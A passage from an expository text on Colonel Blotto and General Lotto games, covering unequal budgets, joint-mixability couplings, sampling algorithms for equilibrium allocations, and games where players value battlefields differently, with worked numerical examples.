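Suppose there are five battlefields, b = 0.15 and each battlefield is worth as much as 0.5 units of resource. In equilibrium, the strong player bids 0.15 on a given battlefield 70% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 0.15. The weak player bids nothing there 70% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. On average, the weak player wins 4.5% of the total value, just enough to cover what it spends. The strong player spends 0.64 on average, compared with the 0.75 it would need to bid 0.15 on every battlefield.

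### How far the value falls below the Lotto value

The table shows the weak player's value for five battlefields. When b = 0.3 and ties are split, the strong player can only approach the value shown.

| b | Solution | Lotto value, b/2 | Blotto value, strong player wins ties | Blotto value, split ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Lotto marginals | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | Theorem 3, upper boundary | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
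| 0.3 | Theorem 3 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | Theorem 3, lower boundary | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.24 | Finite bids, m = 6 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 0.22 | Finite bids, m = 2 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | Strong player matches b everywhere | 0.100 | 0 | 0.040 |

In the range of Theorem 3, the difference between the Lotto and Blotto values is

b/2 − (2/n − 2/(n²b)) = (2 − nb)²/(2n²b).

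The gap between the weak player's Lotto and Blotto payoffs is zero at b = 2/n and grows slowly at first as b falls. With five battlefields, where 2/n = 0.4, the gap is only 0.017 at b = 0.3 but reaches 0.045 at b = 0.25, more than a third of the Lotto payoff.

When b = 0.25, the weak player in the Lotto game contests 1.25 battlefields on average and sometimes bids as much as 0.4. In Blotto it can never bid more than 0.25, so it cannot concentrate its resources in the same way. In equilibrium it contests two battlefields with an average bid of 0.125.

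But the limit on its bids would not hurt the weak player if the strong player kept using its Lotto marginals. Each unit of resource would still earn 1/2, and the weak player would still get 0.125. The weak player gets less in Blotto because the strong player adjusts. Under the Lotto marginals, the strong player bids above 0.25, the weak player's limit, on each battlefield 3/8 of the time, and the part of those bids above 0.25 uses 14% of its budget. In Blotto, the strong player can move those resources to battlefields where they raise its chance of winning.

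For the same reason, a small increase in the weak player's budget can be worth more in Blotto than in Lotto. The extra resources add to its bids and also raise the highest bid that the strong player must guard against. In the range of Theorem 3, the value rises by 2/(n²b²) per unit of budget. With five battlefields, this rate is 0.5 at b = 0.4, the same as in Lotto, and 1.28 at b = 0.25.

The difference between the weak player's payoffs in Blotto and Lotto shrinks as the number of battlefields grows. It is largest at b = 1/n, where the weak player gets 1/(2n) in Lotto and, if it loses ties, nothing in Blotto. With fifty battlefields, the difference is only 1% of the total value.

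## Unequal budgets and battlefields of different value

Roberson's solutions for unequal budgets require battlefields of equal value, and the polygon constructions for battlefields of different value require equal budgets. When both budgets and values differ, the Lotto marginals still give an equilibrium if each player can couple them so that total bids always stay within budget. The strong player bids uniformly between 0 and 2v_i on battlefield i, and the weak player does the same with probability b and otherwise bids 0. The open questions were when such a coupling exists and how a player can sample from it.

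### Groups of equal battlefields

In 2014, Schwartz and colleagues found a coupling for games in which every value occurs several times. They group battlefields of equal value and give each group a fixed share of each player's budget. If a group's total value is V_g, the strong player spends exactly V_g on it and the weak player exactly b · V_g. Each group is then a small Blotto game with equal battlefields and the same budget ratio as the full game, and both players use Roberson's construction inside it.

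Suppose three battlefields are worth 0.2 each, four are worth 0.1 each, and b = 0.8. The strong player sets aside 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, and the weak player sets aside 0.48 and 0.32. In Roberson's solution for three battlefields, the highest bid is 2/3 of the strong player's budget, so here it is 2/3 of 0.6, or 0.4. For the four battlefields in the second group, it is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Both bids are twice the battlefield's value, as the Lotto marginals require. Knowing the fixed shares doesn't help an opponent, because expected payoffs depend only on the marginals.

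The construction requires more than 2/b battlefields in every group:

2/n_g < b, where n_g is the number of battlefields in group g.

Every value must therefore occur at least three times. When b = 0.5, each must occur at least five times, and when b = 0.1, at least 21 times. The method cannot be used if even one battlefield has a value that no other battlefield shares. The excluded cases include most lists of values one might write down, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although Schwartz and colleagues describe these cases as "of limited practical interest".

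The condition is so strict because each group's share of the budget is fixed. If b falls to 0.6 in the example with seven battlefields, the group of three no longer qualifies. The weak player should sometimes bid almost 0.4 on one of these three battlefields, but the group's share of the player's budget is only 0.36. The player's whole budget is 0.6, so the bid would fit if the player could take resources from the other group on that draw.

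### When random bids can have a constant sum

Without fixed shares, the player faces the general problem of joint mixability, which is to determine when random variables with given marginals can have a constant sum. *Joint Mixability* (Wang and Wang, 2015) mentions risk management as an important application, since a bank may know how large each of its losses could be but not how they depend on one another.

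Wang (2014), in *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability*, introduces complete mixability with the example of a factory that builds several machines at once. Each machine needs one worker for every production step, and the workers differ in speed. The company wants to assign workers so that all machines take the same time to build. The working times for each step correspond to a marginal, and the assignment of workers to machines corresponds to a coupling. Finding the best assignment is NP-complete even when all the times are whole numbers, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

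If a constant sum exists, it must equal the sum of the averages, but some sets of variables cannot have a constant sum. Perchet and colleagues give the example of three variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their averages sum to 1.5, but their total is always a whole number.

Wang and Wang begin with a condition that jointly mixable variables must satisfy. Suppose the bid on battlefield i ranges from 0 to ℓ_i, and the total is always B. Then

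max ℓ_i ≤ B ≤ Σ ℓ_i − max ℓ_i.

The first inequality holds because no bid can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any single bid. The second holds because when the bid with the longest range is close to 0, the other bids must add up to almost the whole total. The three variables that are each 0 or 1 satisfy both inequalities, because 1 ≤ 1.5 ≤ 2, so the condition is not sufficient for every kind of distribution.

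Wang and Wang's main theorem is that the condition is sufficient when every variable has a density that never increases, so that high bids are never more likely than low ones. They report that this had been a conjecture for about four years. For uniform bids starting at 0, B is half the sum of the ranges, and the condition requires that no range be longer than all the others combined. The sides of a polygon satisfy the same condition, which is why the triangle method works for equal budgets.

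The proof relies on two properties of couplings. If two couplings always give the same total, a player who tosses a coin to choose between them also gets that total, and the resulting marginals are averages of the original ones. A limit of couplings with the same total also has that total. It is therefore enough to approximate the distributions by simpler ones and break those into pieces that can be coupled. Wang and Wang use staircase-shaped densities and induction on the number of steps. Wang notes that such proofs are long and leave it unclear how the variables depend on one another. The theorem proves that a coupling exists but does not give a Blotto player a way to draw from it.

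The weak player's marginals need one more step because they have an atom at 0 and so no density there. Perchet and colleagues spread the atom evenly over a small interval from 0 to δ and adjust the probabilities to keep the average bid unchanged. For a battlefield worth 0.4, with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, the bid is uniform between 0 and 0.8 with probability 0.797 instead of 0.8, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.01. This density never increases as the bid grows, so the theorem applies. As δ shrinks to 0, the couplings have a limit with the original marginals and the same total.

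### The largest battlefield decides

For common values, Perchet and colleagues conclude that both players can couple their Lotto marginals if and only if

max v_i ≤ b/2.

The highest bid on battlefield i is 2v_i for both players. The strong player's total is 1, so every v_i must be at most 1/2. The weak player's total is b, so every v_i must also be at most b/2, which is at least as strict. The second inequality in Wang and Wang's condition then holds automatically, because the ranges sum to 2 and the longest is at most b, so the others sum to at least 2 − b, which is never less than 1.

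If v_i is greater than b/2, the weak player's bids on battlefield i exceed its entire budget with probability

b · (2v_i − b)/(2v_i),

and no coupling can remove these bids, because it leaves the marginals unchanged.

When all battlefields have the same value, the condition becomes 1/n ≤ b/2, or b ≥ 2/n, which is Roberson's threshold. In general, the condition depends on the number of battlefields only through the largest value. If one battlefield is worth more than b/2, the condition fails no matter how finely the smaller ones are divided. In the 2008 US presidential election, the largest state had 55 of the 538 electoral votes. If two candidates wanted to maximise their total electoral votes, the weaker one would need just over 20% of the stronger one's budget for the condition to hold.

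Schwartz and colleagues use a similar condition. Each battlefield in a group of n_g is worth 1/n_g of the group's total value, and they require this share to be less than b/2. Perchet and colleagues instead compare each battlefield's value with the value of the whole game.

With four battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the highest Lotto bids are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If b = 0.8, the condition holds with equality, since the largest battlefield is worth b/2. The weak player can bid up to its whole budget on that battlefield, and when it does, it bids almost nothing on the other three. The value of the game is 0.4.

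The strong player's coupling is simple in this case because 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.2. It can draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and bid

(0.8U, 0.6(1 − U), 0.4(1 − U), 0.2U).

The first and last bids sum to U, and the middle two sum to 1 − U. The weak player's coupling is harder to construct because of the zero bids, and the section below on drawing an allocation explains it.

If b falls to 0.7, the highest Lotto bids stay the same, but the highest bid on the first battlefield, 0.8, now exceeds the weak player's budget. The weak player would have to bid more than 0.7 there with probability 0.7 × 0.1/0.8, or 8.75%. This makes the coupling impossible, even though the highest bids on the other three battlefields are within the budget.

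### The weak player's value after the condition fails

The strong player's marginals do not depend on b. As long as no battlefield is worth more than 1/2, the strong player can still couple them, and they limit the weak player's payoff to 1/2 per unit of resource. The value is therefore at most b/2, or 0.35 in the example with b = 0.7, even when some battlefield is worth more than b/2. The weak player may be unable to guarantee this much, because its guarantee depended on marginals that no longer fit its budget.

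In this example, the strong player can do slightly better than by using the Lotto marginals. Suppose it wins ties. On the first battlefield, it bids 0.7 with probability 13% and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 0.7. It never bids more than 0.7 there, since the weak player cannot bid more than that. This saves a small amount, which it uses to extend the range of its uniform bids on the other battlefields by 0.7%. Each unit of resource now earns the weak player at most 0.4966, for a total of at most 0.3476.

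The weak player can guarantee the same amount by using the same ranges. It bids 0 on the first battlefield 33% of the time and on each of the others 23% of the time, and otherwise bids uniformly. It can couple these marginals because its highest bid, 0.7, equals its budget. Replacing each of the strong player's bids with the shortfall from the highest bid on that battlefield shows that its coupling exists for a similar reason. The value is therefore 0.3476, which is 0.7% below b/2. If the players split ties, the strong player can get arbitrarily close to this result by bidding slightly more than 0.7 instead of exactly 0.7.

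If a battlefield is worth more than 1/2, the argument for the b/2 bound fails, because the strong player's Lotto bids on that battlefield can exceed its budget.

### Drawing an allocation

When the largest value is at most b/2, a player still needs a way to draw bids that have the right marginals and always add up to the budget. Perchet and colleagues published the first general method in 2022, and Bichler and Ghosh published a faster one in November 2026. In both methods, the player first chooses which battlefields to contest, then merges bids until at most four remain, and then couples the remaining bids.

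The weak player starts with a participation probability of b on every battlefield. The player wants to replace these probabilities with 0 or 1 wherever possible, because 0 gives a bid that is always 0 and needs no coupling, while 1 gives a uniform bid, which is easy to merge with others. Bichler and Ghosh again use random rounding, in which the player trades probability between two battlefields at a time.

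When battlefields differ in value, the two probabilities do not change by the same amount. If p_i is the participation probability, the average bid on battlefield i is p_i · v_i, so each trade must keep the sum of these products fixed. In the example with b = 0.8, the player can begin with the battlefields worth 0.4 and 0.1. It has two choices:

- Raise the first probability from 0.8 to 1 and lower the second from 0.8 to 0.
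- Lower the first from 0.8 to 0.75 and raise the second from 0.8 to 1.

The player chooses the first option with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, which keeps both participation probabilities at 0.8 on average. The player then does the same with the battlefields worth 0.3 and 0.2, and makes another trade if two probabilities are still strictly between 0 and 1. This procedure has five possible results.

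| Battlefield worth 0.4 | Worth 0.3 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0.1 | Probability of this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

Each battlefield's participation probability averages 0.8 over the five rows, so the rounding does not change the marginals. In every row, the average bids sum to 0.8, and at most one battlefield still has a participation probability strictly between 0 and 1. The bid there is zero with some probability and otherwise drawn from a uniform distribution.

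Perchet and colleagues construct such rows differently. They treat the list of starting probabilities as a point in a many-sided region and write it as an average of the region's corners. This produces at most n rows, and the player computes all of them before drawing one. In Bichler and Ghosh's method, the player makes at most n − 1 trades and computes only the row they use.

The player next merges the uniform bids, much as the triangle method groups battlefields. The player treats several bids as a single uniform bid over their combined range, which must be no longer than the budget. At the end, the player divides the merged bid among the original bids in proportion to their ranges.

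Bichler and Ghosh go through the uniform bids in order and start a new group whenever the next bid would make the current group's combined range too long. This gives at most three groups. The average of each uniform bid is half its range, and the averages sum to at most b, so the ranges sum to at most 2b. With four groups, the first two would have a combined range of more than b, and so would the last two, which would exceed that total. Perchet and colleagues instead repeatedly merge the two shortest ranges until three are left. Either way, the player has at most three uniform bids and one mixed bid to couple.

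In the third row of the table, the player contests the battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Their ranges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The last two merge into a range of 0.8, so the player can draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and bid

(0.8U, 0.6(1 − U), 0, 0.2(1 − U)).

If U = 0.25, the bids are 0.2, 0.45, 0 and 0.15.

### Coupling the last few bids

The fourth row is the most likely, and it leaves three bids to couple. The bid on the battlefield worth 0.4 is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.8. The bid on the battlefield worth 0.3 has a range of 0.6, and so does the bid on the last two battlefields when merged. Bichler and Ghosh couple such bids by choosing a line segment at random and then a point on it. The segments here are as follows.

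| Probability | Battlefield worth 0.4 | Battlefield worth 0.3 | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | from 0.6 to 0.2 | from 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 1/4 | from 0.8 to 0 | from 0 to 0.6 | from 0 to 0.2 |
| 1/4 | from 0.8 to 0 | from 0 to 0.2 | from 0 to 0.6 |

The bids sum to 0.8 at both ends of each segment and therefore everywhere between them. On the battlefield worth 0.3, the bid falls below 0.2 with probability 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/3. The bid is uniform on either side of 0.2, so it is uniform between 0 and 0.6, as required. If the player draws the point on the first segment where the bids are 0, 0.5 and 0.3, it splits the 0.3 between the last two battlefields in proportion to their values and bids 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the four battlefields.

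Bichler and Ghosh give formulas that produce at most seven segments for any three bids that satisfy the coupling condition. The segments join corners of the polygon that contains the permitted allocations, as in the three-battlefield strategy for Roberson's game.

Some cases leave four bids. With five equal battlefields and b = 0.7, rounding gives three uniform bids, X_1, X_2 and X_3, and one mixed bid, X_4, which is 0 half of the time. All the ranges are 0.4, so merging any two would give 0.8, more than the budget. Bichler and Ghosh introduce a helper variable Z, uniform between 0 and 0.2, and solve two smaller problems:

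X_3 + X_4 + Z = 0.4,

X_1 + X_2 + (0.2 − Z) = 0.5.

Since 0.2 − Z is also uniform between 0 and 0.2, each line is a coupling of three bids. Adding the two lines cancels Z and leaves X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 = 0.7.

For the first line, the player can toss a coin. On heads, Z and X_3 both rise from 0 to 0.2 along the segment while X_4 falls from 0.4 to 0. On tails, X_3 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while Z falls from 0.2 to 0, and X_4 stays at 0. If the coin lands heads and Z = 0.05, then X_3 = 0.05 and X_4 = 0.3. By the second line, X_1 + X_2 must then be 0.35, so the player might draw X_1 = 0.25 and X_2 = 0.1.

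This method fails when the mixed bid is rarely positive but can then be very large. Suppose the budget is 1, three bids are uniform between 0 and 0.6, and the fourth is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. No helper variable works for these bids, so the player first decides whether the fourth bid is 0:

- With probability 0.2, the fourth bid is uniform between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. The other three bids must average 0.5 in total, so the player makes each of them uniform between 0 and 1/3.
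- With probability 0.8, the fourth bid is 0 and the other three must sum to 1. Each of them lies below 1/3 with probability 4/9 and above it with probability 5/9.

Overall, each of the first three bids is below 1/3 with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/9 = 5/9, the same as for a uniform bid between 0 and 0.6.

The second case is still difficult because the three bids are no longer uniform and have higher densities near the top of the range. Bichler and Ghosh therefore work with each bid's shortfall from 0.6, which has a higher density near 0. Each shortfall is a mixture of two uniform distributions, one between 0 and 0.6 and the other between 0 and 0.267. Another round of random rounding leaves at most one such mixture, and Bichler and Ghosh give explicit formulas for coupling it with two uniform variables. They prove that this second method works whenever the helper variable fails, so their construction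 also proves that the b/2 condition is sufficient, without using Wang and Wang's theorem.

### The 2022 method and its cost

Perchet and colleagues thought that explicit couplings of the last four bids were possible only under strong additional conditions, so they computed an approximate coupling. Their method divides the bid ranges into small cells of width h and uses a table with a probability for each combination of cells for the three uniform bids and a rounding term of 0, 1 or 2 cells. The budget then determines the cell of the fourth bid.

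At first, all entries in the table are equal, so the marginals are wrong. The algorithm finds the bid whose marginal is furthest from its target and rescales the entries to correct that marginal. This changes the other marginals, so the algorithm repeats the step until the remaining errors are small enough. Sinkhorn studied this kind of scaling for matrices in the 1960s, and Perchet and colleagues apply it to a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions.

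The player then draws an entry from the table, spreads the bids within their cells, adjusts them near the ends of their ranges and gives the rest of the budget to the fourth bid. The bids always sum to the budget, but their marginals are only approximately correct, so the result is an ε-equilibrium.

The sampling step in the 2022 paper contains a mistake. It draws the first three cells independently, each from its own list of scaling factors, and uses the fourth bid's factors only to choose the rounding term. This does not reproduce the joint probabilities in the table, because the fourth bid's factors also affect which combinations of the first three cells are likely. A player can avoid the problem by drawing directly from the completed table.

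When ε is small, the amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the table. For ε = 0.01, Perchet and colleagues' settings give the strong player cells of width 0.00125. If the three merged bids each have a range of 2/3, the table has about 450 million entries. Halving ε makes the table eight times as large and roughly doubles the bound on the number of corrections.

In total, Perchet and colleagues need on the order of

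n² + ε⁻⁴ · log(1/ε)

operations to compute the approximate strategy and draw an allocation. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2024), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game Using Multimarginal Couplings*, the journal version, give the same rate apart from logarithmic factors. It does not depend on the budgets or the battlefield values.

Bichler and Ghosh's method takes on the order of n operations to set up an exact equilibrium and the same for each draw. The rounding and merging steps each go through the battlefields once, and coupling the last few bids takes a fixed number of operations. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, since writing down n bids takes n steps.

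This result assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers and perfectly uniform random draws. A computer that produces only fractions cannot always sample from an exact equilibrium. For example, with three equal battlefields and equal budgets, every equilibrium has continuous uniform marginals, which such a computer cannot sample exactly.

Bichler and Ghosh also give a version for ordinary computers, which draws from a fine grid of fractions and still spends exactly the full budget on each draw. It is an ε-equilibrium, but reducing ε takes little extra computation. The number of random bits per draw grows in proportion to n + k, where k is log₂(1/ε) rounded up. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.000001 raises k from 7 to 20, whereas the ε⁻⁴ term in the running time of the 2022 method grows by a factor of 10¹⁶.

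## Players who value the same battlefield differently

So far, both players have put the same value on each battlefield. In this section, v_i is the strong player's value for battlefield i and w_i is the weak player's. Each player's values sum to 1, and each player tries to maximize the total value it places on the battlefields it wins. The game is no longer constant-sum, so a bid can lower the rival's payoff by much more than it raises the bidder's.

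### Why equilibria can differ in payoff

Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a constant-sum game. To see why, take two equilibria, P and Q. Start from Q and let the strong player switch to its strategy from P. It was already playing a best reply, so the switch cannot raise its payoff and, because the payoffs have a constant sum, cannot lower the weak player's. Now let the weak player also switch to its strategy from P. This is a best reply to the strong player's new strategy, so the weak player's payoff cannot fall. The weak player therefore gets at least as much in P as in Q, and the same argument with P and Q swapped shows that it gets no more.

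With player-specific values, the first switch can hurt the weak player without helping the strong player. The argument then fails, and P and Q need not yield the same payoffs.

### Two prices and their ratio

The Lotto game still splits into one all-pay auction per battlefield, because pricing the resource never required the players to agree on values. The weak player acts as if battlefield i were worth w_i/λ_W units of resource, and the strong player acts as if it were worth v_i/λ_S. Kovenock and Roberson build their solution on the ratio of the two prices,

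γ = λ_W/λ_S.

The weak player is the high-valuation bidder wherever w_i/v_i is greater than γ, and the strong player has that role on the other battlefields. (Perchet and colleagues use the inverse ratio, so their γ is 1/γ here.)

Both players' bids on battlefield i run from 0 to the lower of the two valuations,

t_i = min(w_i/λ_W, v_i/λ_S).

The marginals are:

- If w_i/v_i > γ, the weak player bids uniformly on [0, t_i]. The strong player bids 0 with probability 1 − γv_i/w_i, and otherwise uniformly on [0, t_i].
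- If w_i/v_i ≤ γ, the strong player bids uniformly on [0, t_i]. The weak player bids 0 with probability 1 − w_i/(γv_i), and otherwise uniformly on [0, t_i].

With common values, every ratio w_i/v_i is 1 and γ is 1/b, which gives the Lotto marginals from the second section.

Call the first set of battlefields H and the second set L. The high-valuation bidder wins whenever its rival stays out and half of the time otherwise. Adding up over the battlefields gives

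weak player's payoff = Σ_H (w_i − γv_i/2) + Σ_L w_i²/(2γv_i),

strong player's payoff = Σ_L (v_i − w_i/(2γ)) + Σ_H γv_i²/(2w_i).

Kovenock and Roberson prove that every Lotto equilibrium has this form. In any equilibrium, a player cannot gain by replacing its bid distribution on one battlefield with another that has the same average. The two players' distributions on that battlefield must therefore be an equilibrium of a Lotto game on that battlefield alone, with the average bids as budgets. This game has only one equilibrium when both budgets are positive, and they are, because Kovenock and Roberson show that both players spend something on every battlefield.

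### Finding γ

The average bids must add up to the budgets:

(1/(2λ_S)) · [Σ_H v_i + (1/γ²) · Σ_L w_i²/v_i] = b,

(1/(2λ_W)) · [γ² · Σ_H v_i²/w_i + Σ_L w_i] = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other leaves an equation in γ alone:

bγ³ · Σ_H v_i²/w_i − γ² · Σ_H v_i + bγ · Σ_L w_i − Σ_L w_i²/v_i = 0.

A battlefield moves from H to L when γ rises past its ratio w_i/v_i. Between neighbouring ratios the sets H and L are fixed, so the equation is a cubic, but the cubic differs from one interval to the next. The pieces join without a jump, because when γ equals a battlefield's ratio, that battlefield contributes the same amount whether it is in H or L.

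Perchet and colleagues use a rearrangement that, in the notation here, turns the left-hand side into

Σ (bγ − w_i/v_i) · min(γ²v_i²/w_i, w_i).

The second factor is always positive. The sum is therefore negative if bγ is below every ratio and positive if bγ is above every ratio. It must be zero somewhere in between, so at least one solution exists. With common values, all the terms change sign together at γ = 1/b, so that is the only solution. When the ratios differ, some terms can be positive while others are negative, and the sum can cross zero more than once.

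Perchet and colleagues find every solution by sorting the n ratios, solving the cubic on each of the n + 1 intervals, and keeping the roots that lie inside their interval. A cubic has at most three roots, so there are at most 3n + 3 solutions. The search needs on the order of n log n operations, and sorting takes most of the time. They also show that every solution lies between 1/(b · Σ v_i²/w_i) and (1/b) · Σ w_i²/v_i.

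The first section had an example in which the strong player values three battlefields at 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 and the weak player values them at 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. The ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. If b = 0.8, the cubic for γ between 1 and 2.5 is

0.064γ³ − 0.2γ² + 0.4γ − 0.38 = 0,

which gives γ = 1.559. The other intervals contain no solutions. The prices are λ_W = 0.347 and λ_S = 0.223, and the marginals are as follows.

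| Battlefield | Strong player's value | Weak player's value | Highest bid | Strong player bids 0 | Weak player bids 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.576 | never | 74% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.864 | never | 36% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.898 | 38% | never |

The strong player has the larger budget but allocates nothing to the third battlefield more than a third of the time. The weak player earns 0.466 and the strong player 0.702. With common values, they would earn 0.4 and 0.6, so both gain from valuing the battlefields differently.

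### One game with five equilibria

Kovenock and Roberson give an example with equal budgets and several equilibria. Since neither player is weaker, call them W and S, after their prices. The battlefields fall into three groups:

- W's favourites are worth 0.81 in total to W and 0.09 to S.
- S's favourites are worth 0.81 in total to S and 0.09 to W.
- The agreed battlefields are worth 0.1 in total to both.

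On each disputed battlefield, one player's value is nine times the other's. The ratios w_i/v_i are therefore 9, 1/9 and 1.

No solution lies outside the range from 1/9 to 9. One player would then be the high-valuation bidder everywhere and would spend more than its rival overall, which is impossible with equal budgets. For γ between 1/9 and 1, the agreed battlefields belong to H, and the equation is

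0.11γ³ − 0.19γ² + 0.09γ − 0.01 = (γ − 1)(0.11γ² − 0.08γ + 0.01) = 0.

The roots are 1 and (4 ± √5)/11, or about 0.160 and 0.567. For γ between 1 and 9, the agreed battlefields belong to L, and the equation is

0.01γ³ − 0.09γ² + 0.19γ − 0.11 = (γ − 1)(0.01γ² − 0.08γ + 0.11) = 0,

with roots 1 and 4 ± √5, or about 1.764 and 6.236. These are the inverses of the earlier roots, because swapping the players turns γ into 1/γ. The two cubics share the root γ = 1, so there are five solutions in all.

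The payoff at γ = 1 is easy to check by hand. On W's favourites, S contests each battlefield with probability 1/9. W wins when S stays out and half of the time otherwise, for a total of 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18. On S's favourites, W wins the remaining 1/18. On the agreed battlefields, both bid uniformly over the same range and each wins half. W's payoff is therefore

0.81 × 17/18 + 0.09 × 1/18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.765 + 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.82,

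and S gets the same.

The table gives the payoffs that Kovenock and Roberson report and shows how each player divides its budget on average. The three percentages are for W's favourites, the agreed battlefields and S's favourites, in that order.

| γ | W's payoff | S's payoff | W's spending | S's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 0.926 | 0.538 | 16%, 17%, 67% | 0.3%, 3%, 97% |
| 0.567 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 41%, 45%, 14% | 3%, 26%, 72% |
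| 1 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 45%, 50%, 5% | 5%, 50%, 45% |
| 1.764 | 0.762 | 0.865 | 72%, 26%, 3% | 14%, 45%, 41% |
| 6.236 | 0.538 | 0.926 | 97%, 3%, 0.3% | 67%, 17%, 16% |

In the first equilibrium, W spends two thirds of its budget on battlefields it hardly values. These battlefields make up most of what S values, so S has to defend them, which takes 97% of its budget. S then has almost nothing left for the other battlefields, and W can win most of them with the remaining third of its own budget. W's large attack earns it only 0.03, but W has no better use for those resources because S is already so weak elsewhere. An extra unit earns W 0.046 on any battlefield where it bids. The same unit would be worth 0.289 to S, more than six times as much.

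As γ rises, W's favourite battlefields become more competitive and S's favourites less so. Both players spend more on W's favourites and less on S's, and their total spending stays the same.

The middle equilibrium has the highest combined payoff, 1.64, and the two extreme ones have the lowest, 1.46. If each player won its own favourites and the two players split the agreed battlefields, the total would be 1.72.

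### Why small changes leave the five equilibria in place

Kovenock and Roberson show that the extra equilibria persist under small changes in the budgets and values, so they are not an accident of the numbers chosen for this very symmetric example. The left-hand side of the equation for γ is negative at γ = 0.12, positive at 0.3, negative at 0.8, positive at 1.3, negative at 4 and positive at 8. It varies continuously with the budgets and values, so a small enough change in either cannot reverse any of these six signs. The equation therefore still has a solution in each of the five gaps between these values of γ. The payoffs also change only slightly, so they remain different.

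This holds even if the change gives every battlefield its own ratio w_i/v_i. Kovenock and Roberson check that the curve crosses zero at the four solutions other than γ = 1. It also crosses zero at γ = 1, where the two cubics meet, with slope 0.04 on both sides. If the curve only touched zero at one of the extra solutions, a small change could move it off zero and eliminate the corresponding equilibria.

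### Meeting the budget on every draw

As with common values, if each player couples their Lotto marginals so that their allocations always meet their budget, the result is a Blotto equilibrium. But now both players' marginals must belong to the same γ.

Kovenock and Roberson give a sufficient condition that uses fixed budget shares for groups of identical battlefields, as in Schwartz and colleagues' construction. Two battlefields now belong to the same group only if both players' values match, and a player's share for a group is its average spending there. Let q_g be the probability that the low-valuation bidder contests a battlefield in group g. This is also the ratio of the two players' budgets within the group, so Roberson's threshold becomes

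2/n_g ≤ q_g for every group g,

where n_g is the number of battlefields in the group. Schwartz and colleagues' condition is a special case, which Kovenock and Roberson say they derived independently after an early version of the more general result had circulated.

Suppose the five-equilibrium example has 40 battlefields: 18 favourites of each player and four agreed ones, each worth 1/40 to both. At γ = 1, the condition just holds for the disputed groups, because q_g and 2/18 are both 1/9. For the agreed group, q_g is 1, well above 2/4. S sets aside 0.05 for W's favourites, chooses two of the 18 at random and bids y on one and 0.05 − y on the other, with y uniform between 0 and 0.05. W sets aside 0.45 for the same group and bids uniformly between 0 and 0.05 on all 18. The roles are reversed on S's favourites. On each agreed battlefield, both players bid uniformly between 0 and 0.25.

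The other four equilibria fail the group condition. At γ = 0.160, S contests each of W's favourites with probability only 0.018, so the group of favourites would need at least 113 battlefields.

But fixed shares are stricter than necessary, as they were for common values. Kovenock and Roberson point out that a coupling certainly cannot exist if some highest bid t_i exceeds a player's budget. Perchet and colleagues use joint mixability to prove that nothing else can go wrong. For a given γ, both players can couple their marginals if and only if

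max t_i ≤ b.

With 40 battlefields, no bid in any of the five equilibria exceeds 0.25. Each therefore has a corresponding Blotto equilibrium with the same payoffs. Bichler and Ghosh can test every γ within the same n log n bound as the search, and their sampler from the last section then works unchanged.

When the players agree on every battlefield's value, the condition reduces to the usual one, that no battlefield is worth more than b/2. For players who disagree only slightly, Perchet and colleagues give a version that does not require solving for γ. If Σ v_i²/w_i and Σ w_i²/v_i are both at most 1 + r², for some r between 0 and 1, it is enough that no w_i exceeds (b/2) · (1 − r).

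### When disagreement alone rules out the Lotto marginals

If the condition fails for every solution γ, no Blotto equilibrium has Lotto marginals. This happens in the example with three battlefields and b = 0.8. Under its only solution, the weak player would sometimes have to bid up to 0.898 on the third battlefield, which is more than its whole budget.

Kovenock and Roberson note that this can happen even when budgets are equal. If b rises to 1 in the same example, the only solution is γ = 1, and both prices are

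½ · (0.2²/0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.29.

The highest bid on the middle battlefield is then 0.3/0.29 = 1.034, slightly more than either player's budget. If both players had the strong player's values, or both had the weak player's, the highest bid on any battlefield would be exactly 1, and the coupling would exist.

Disagreement has this effect because neither player fights very hard for the battlefield that its rival values most. This leaves more resources for the middle battlefield. Both players value it at 0.3, but they spend an average of 0.517 on it.

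Bichler and Ghosh stress that failing the test rules out only this family of equilibria. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, first circulated in 2019, Vu, Loiseau and Silva say that even the existence of an equilibrium with player-specific values has been neither proved nor disproved in general. Perchet and colleagues assert that one exists, but they rely on one of the general theorems whose conditions can fail in Blotto.

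### What a player should do

In a constant-sum game, a player can rely on an equilibrium strategy without knowing what the rival will do, because the strategy guarantees the value of the game. But when values are player-specific, an equilibrium strategy is a best reply only to the rival's equilibrium strategy with the same γ.

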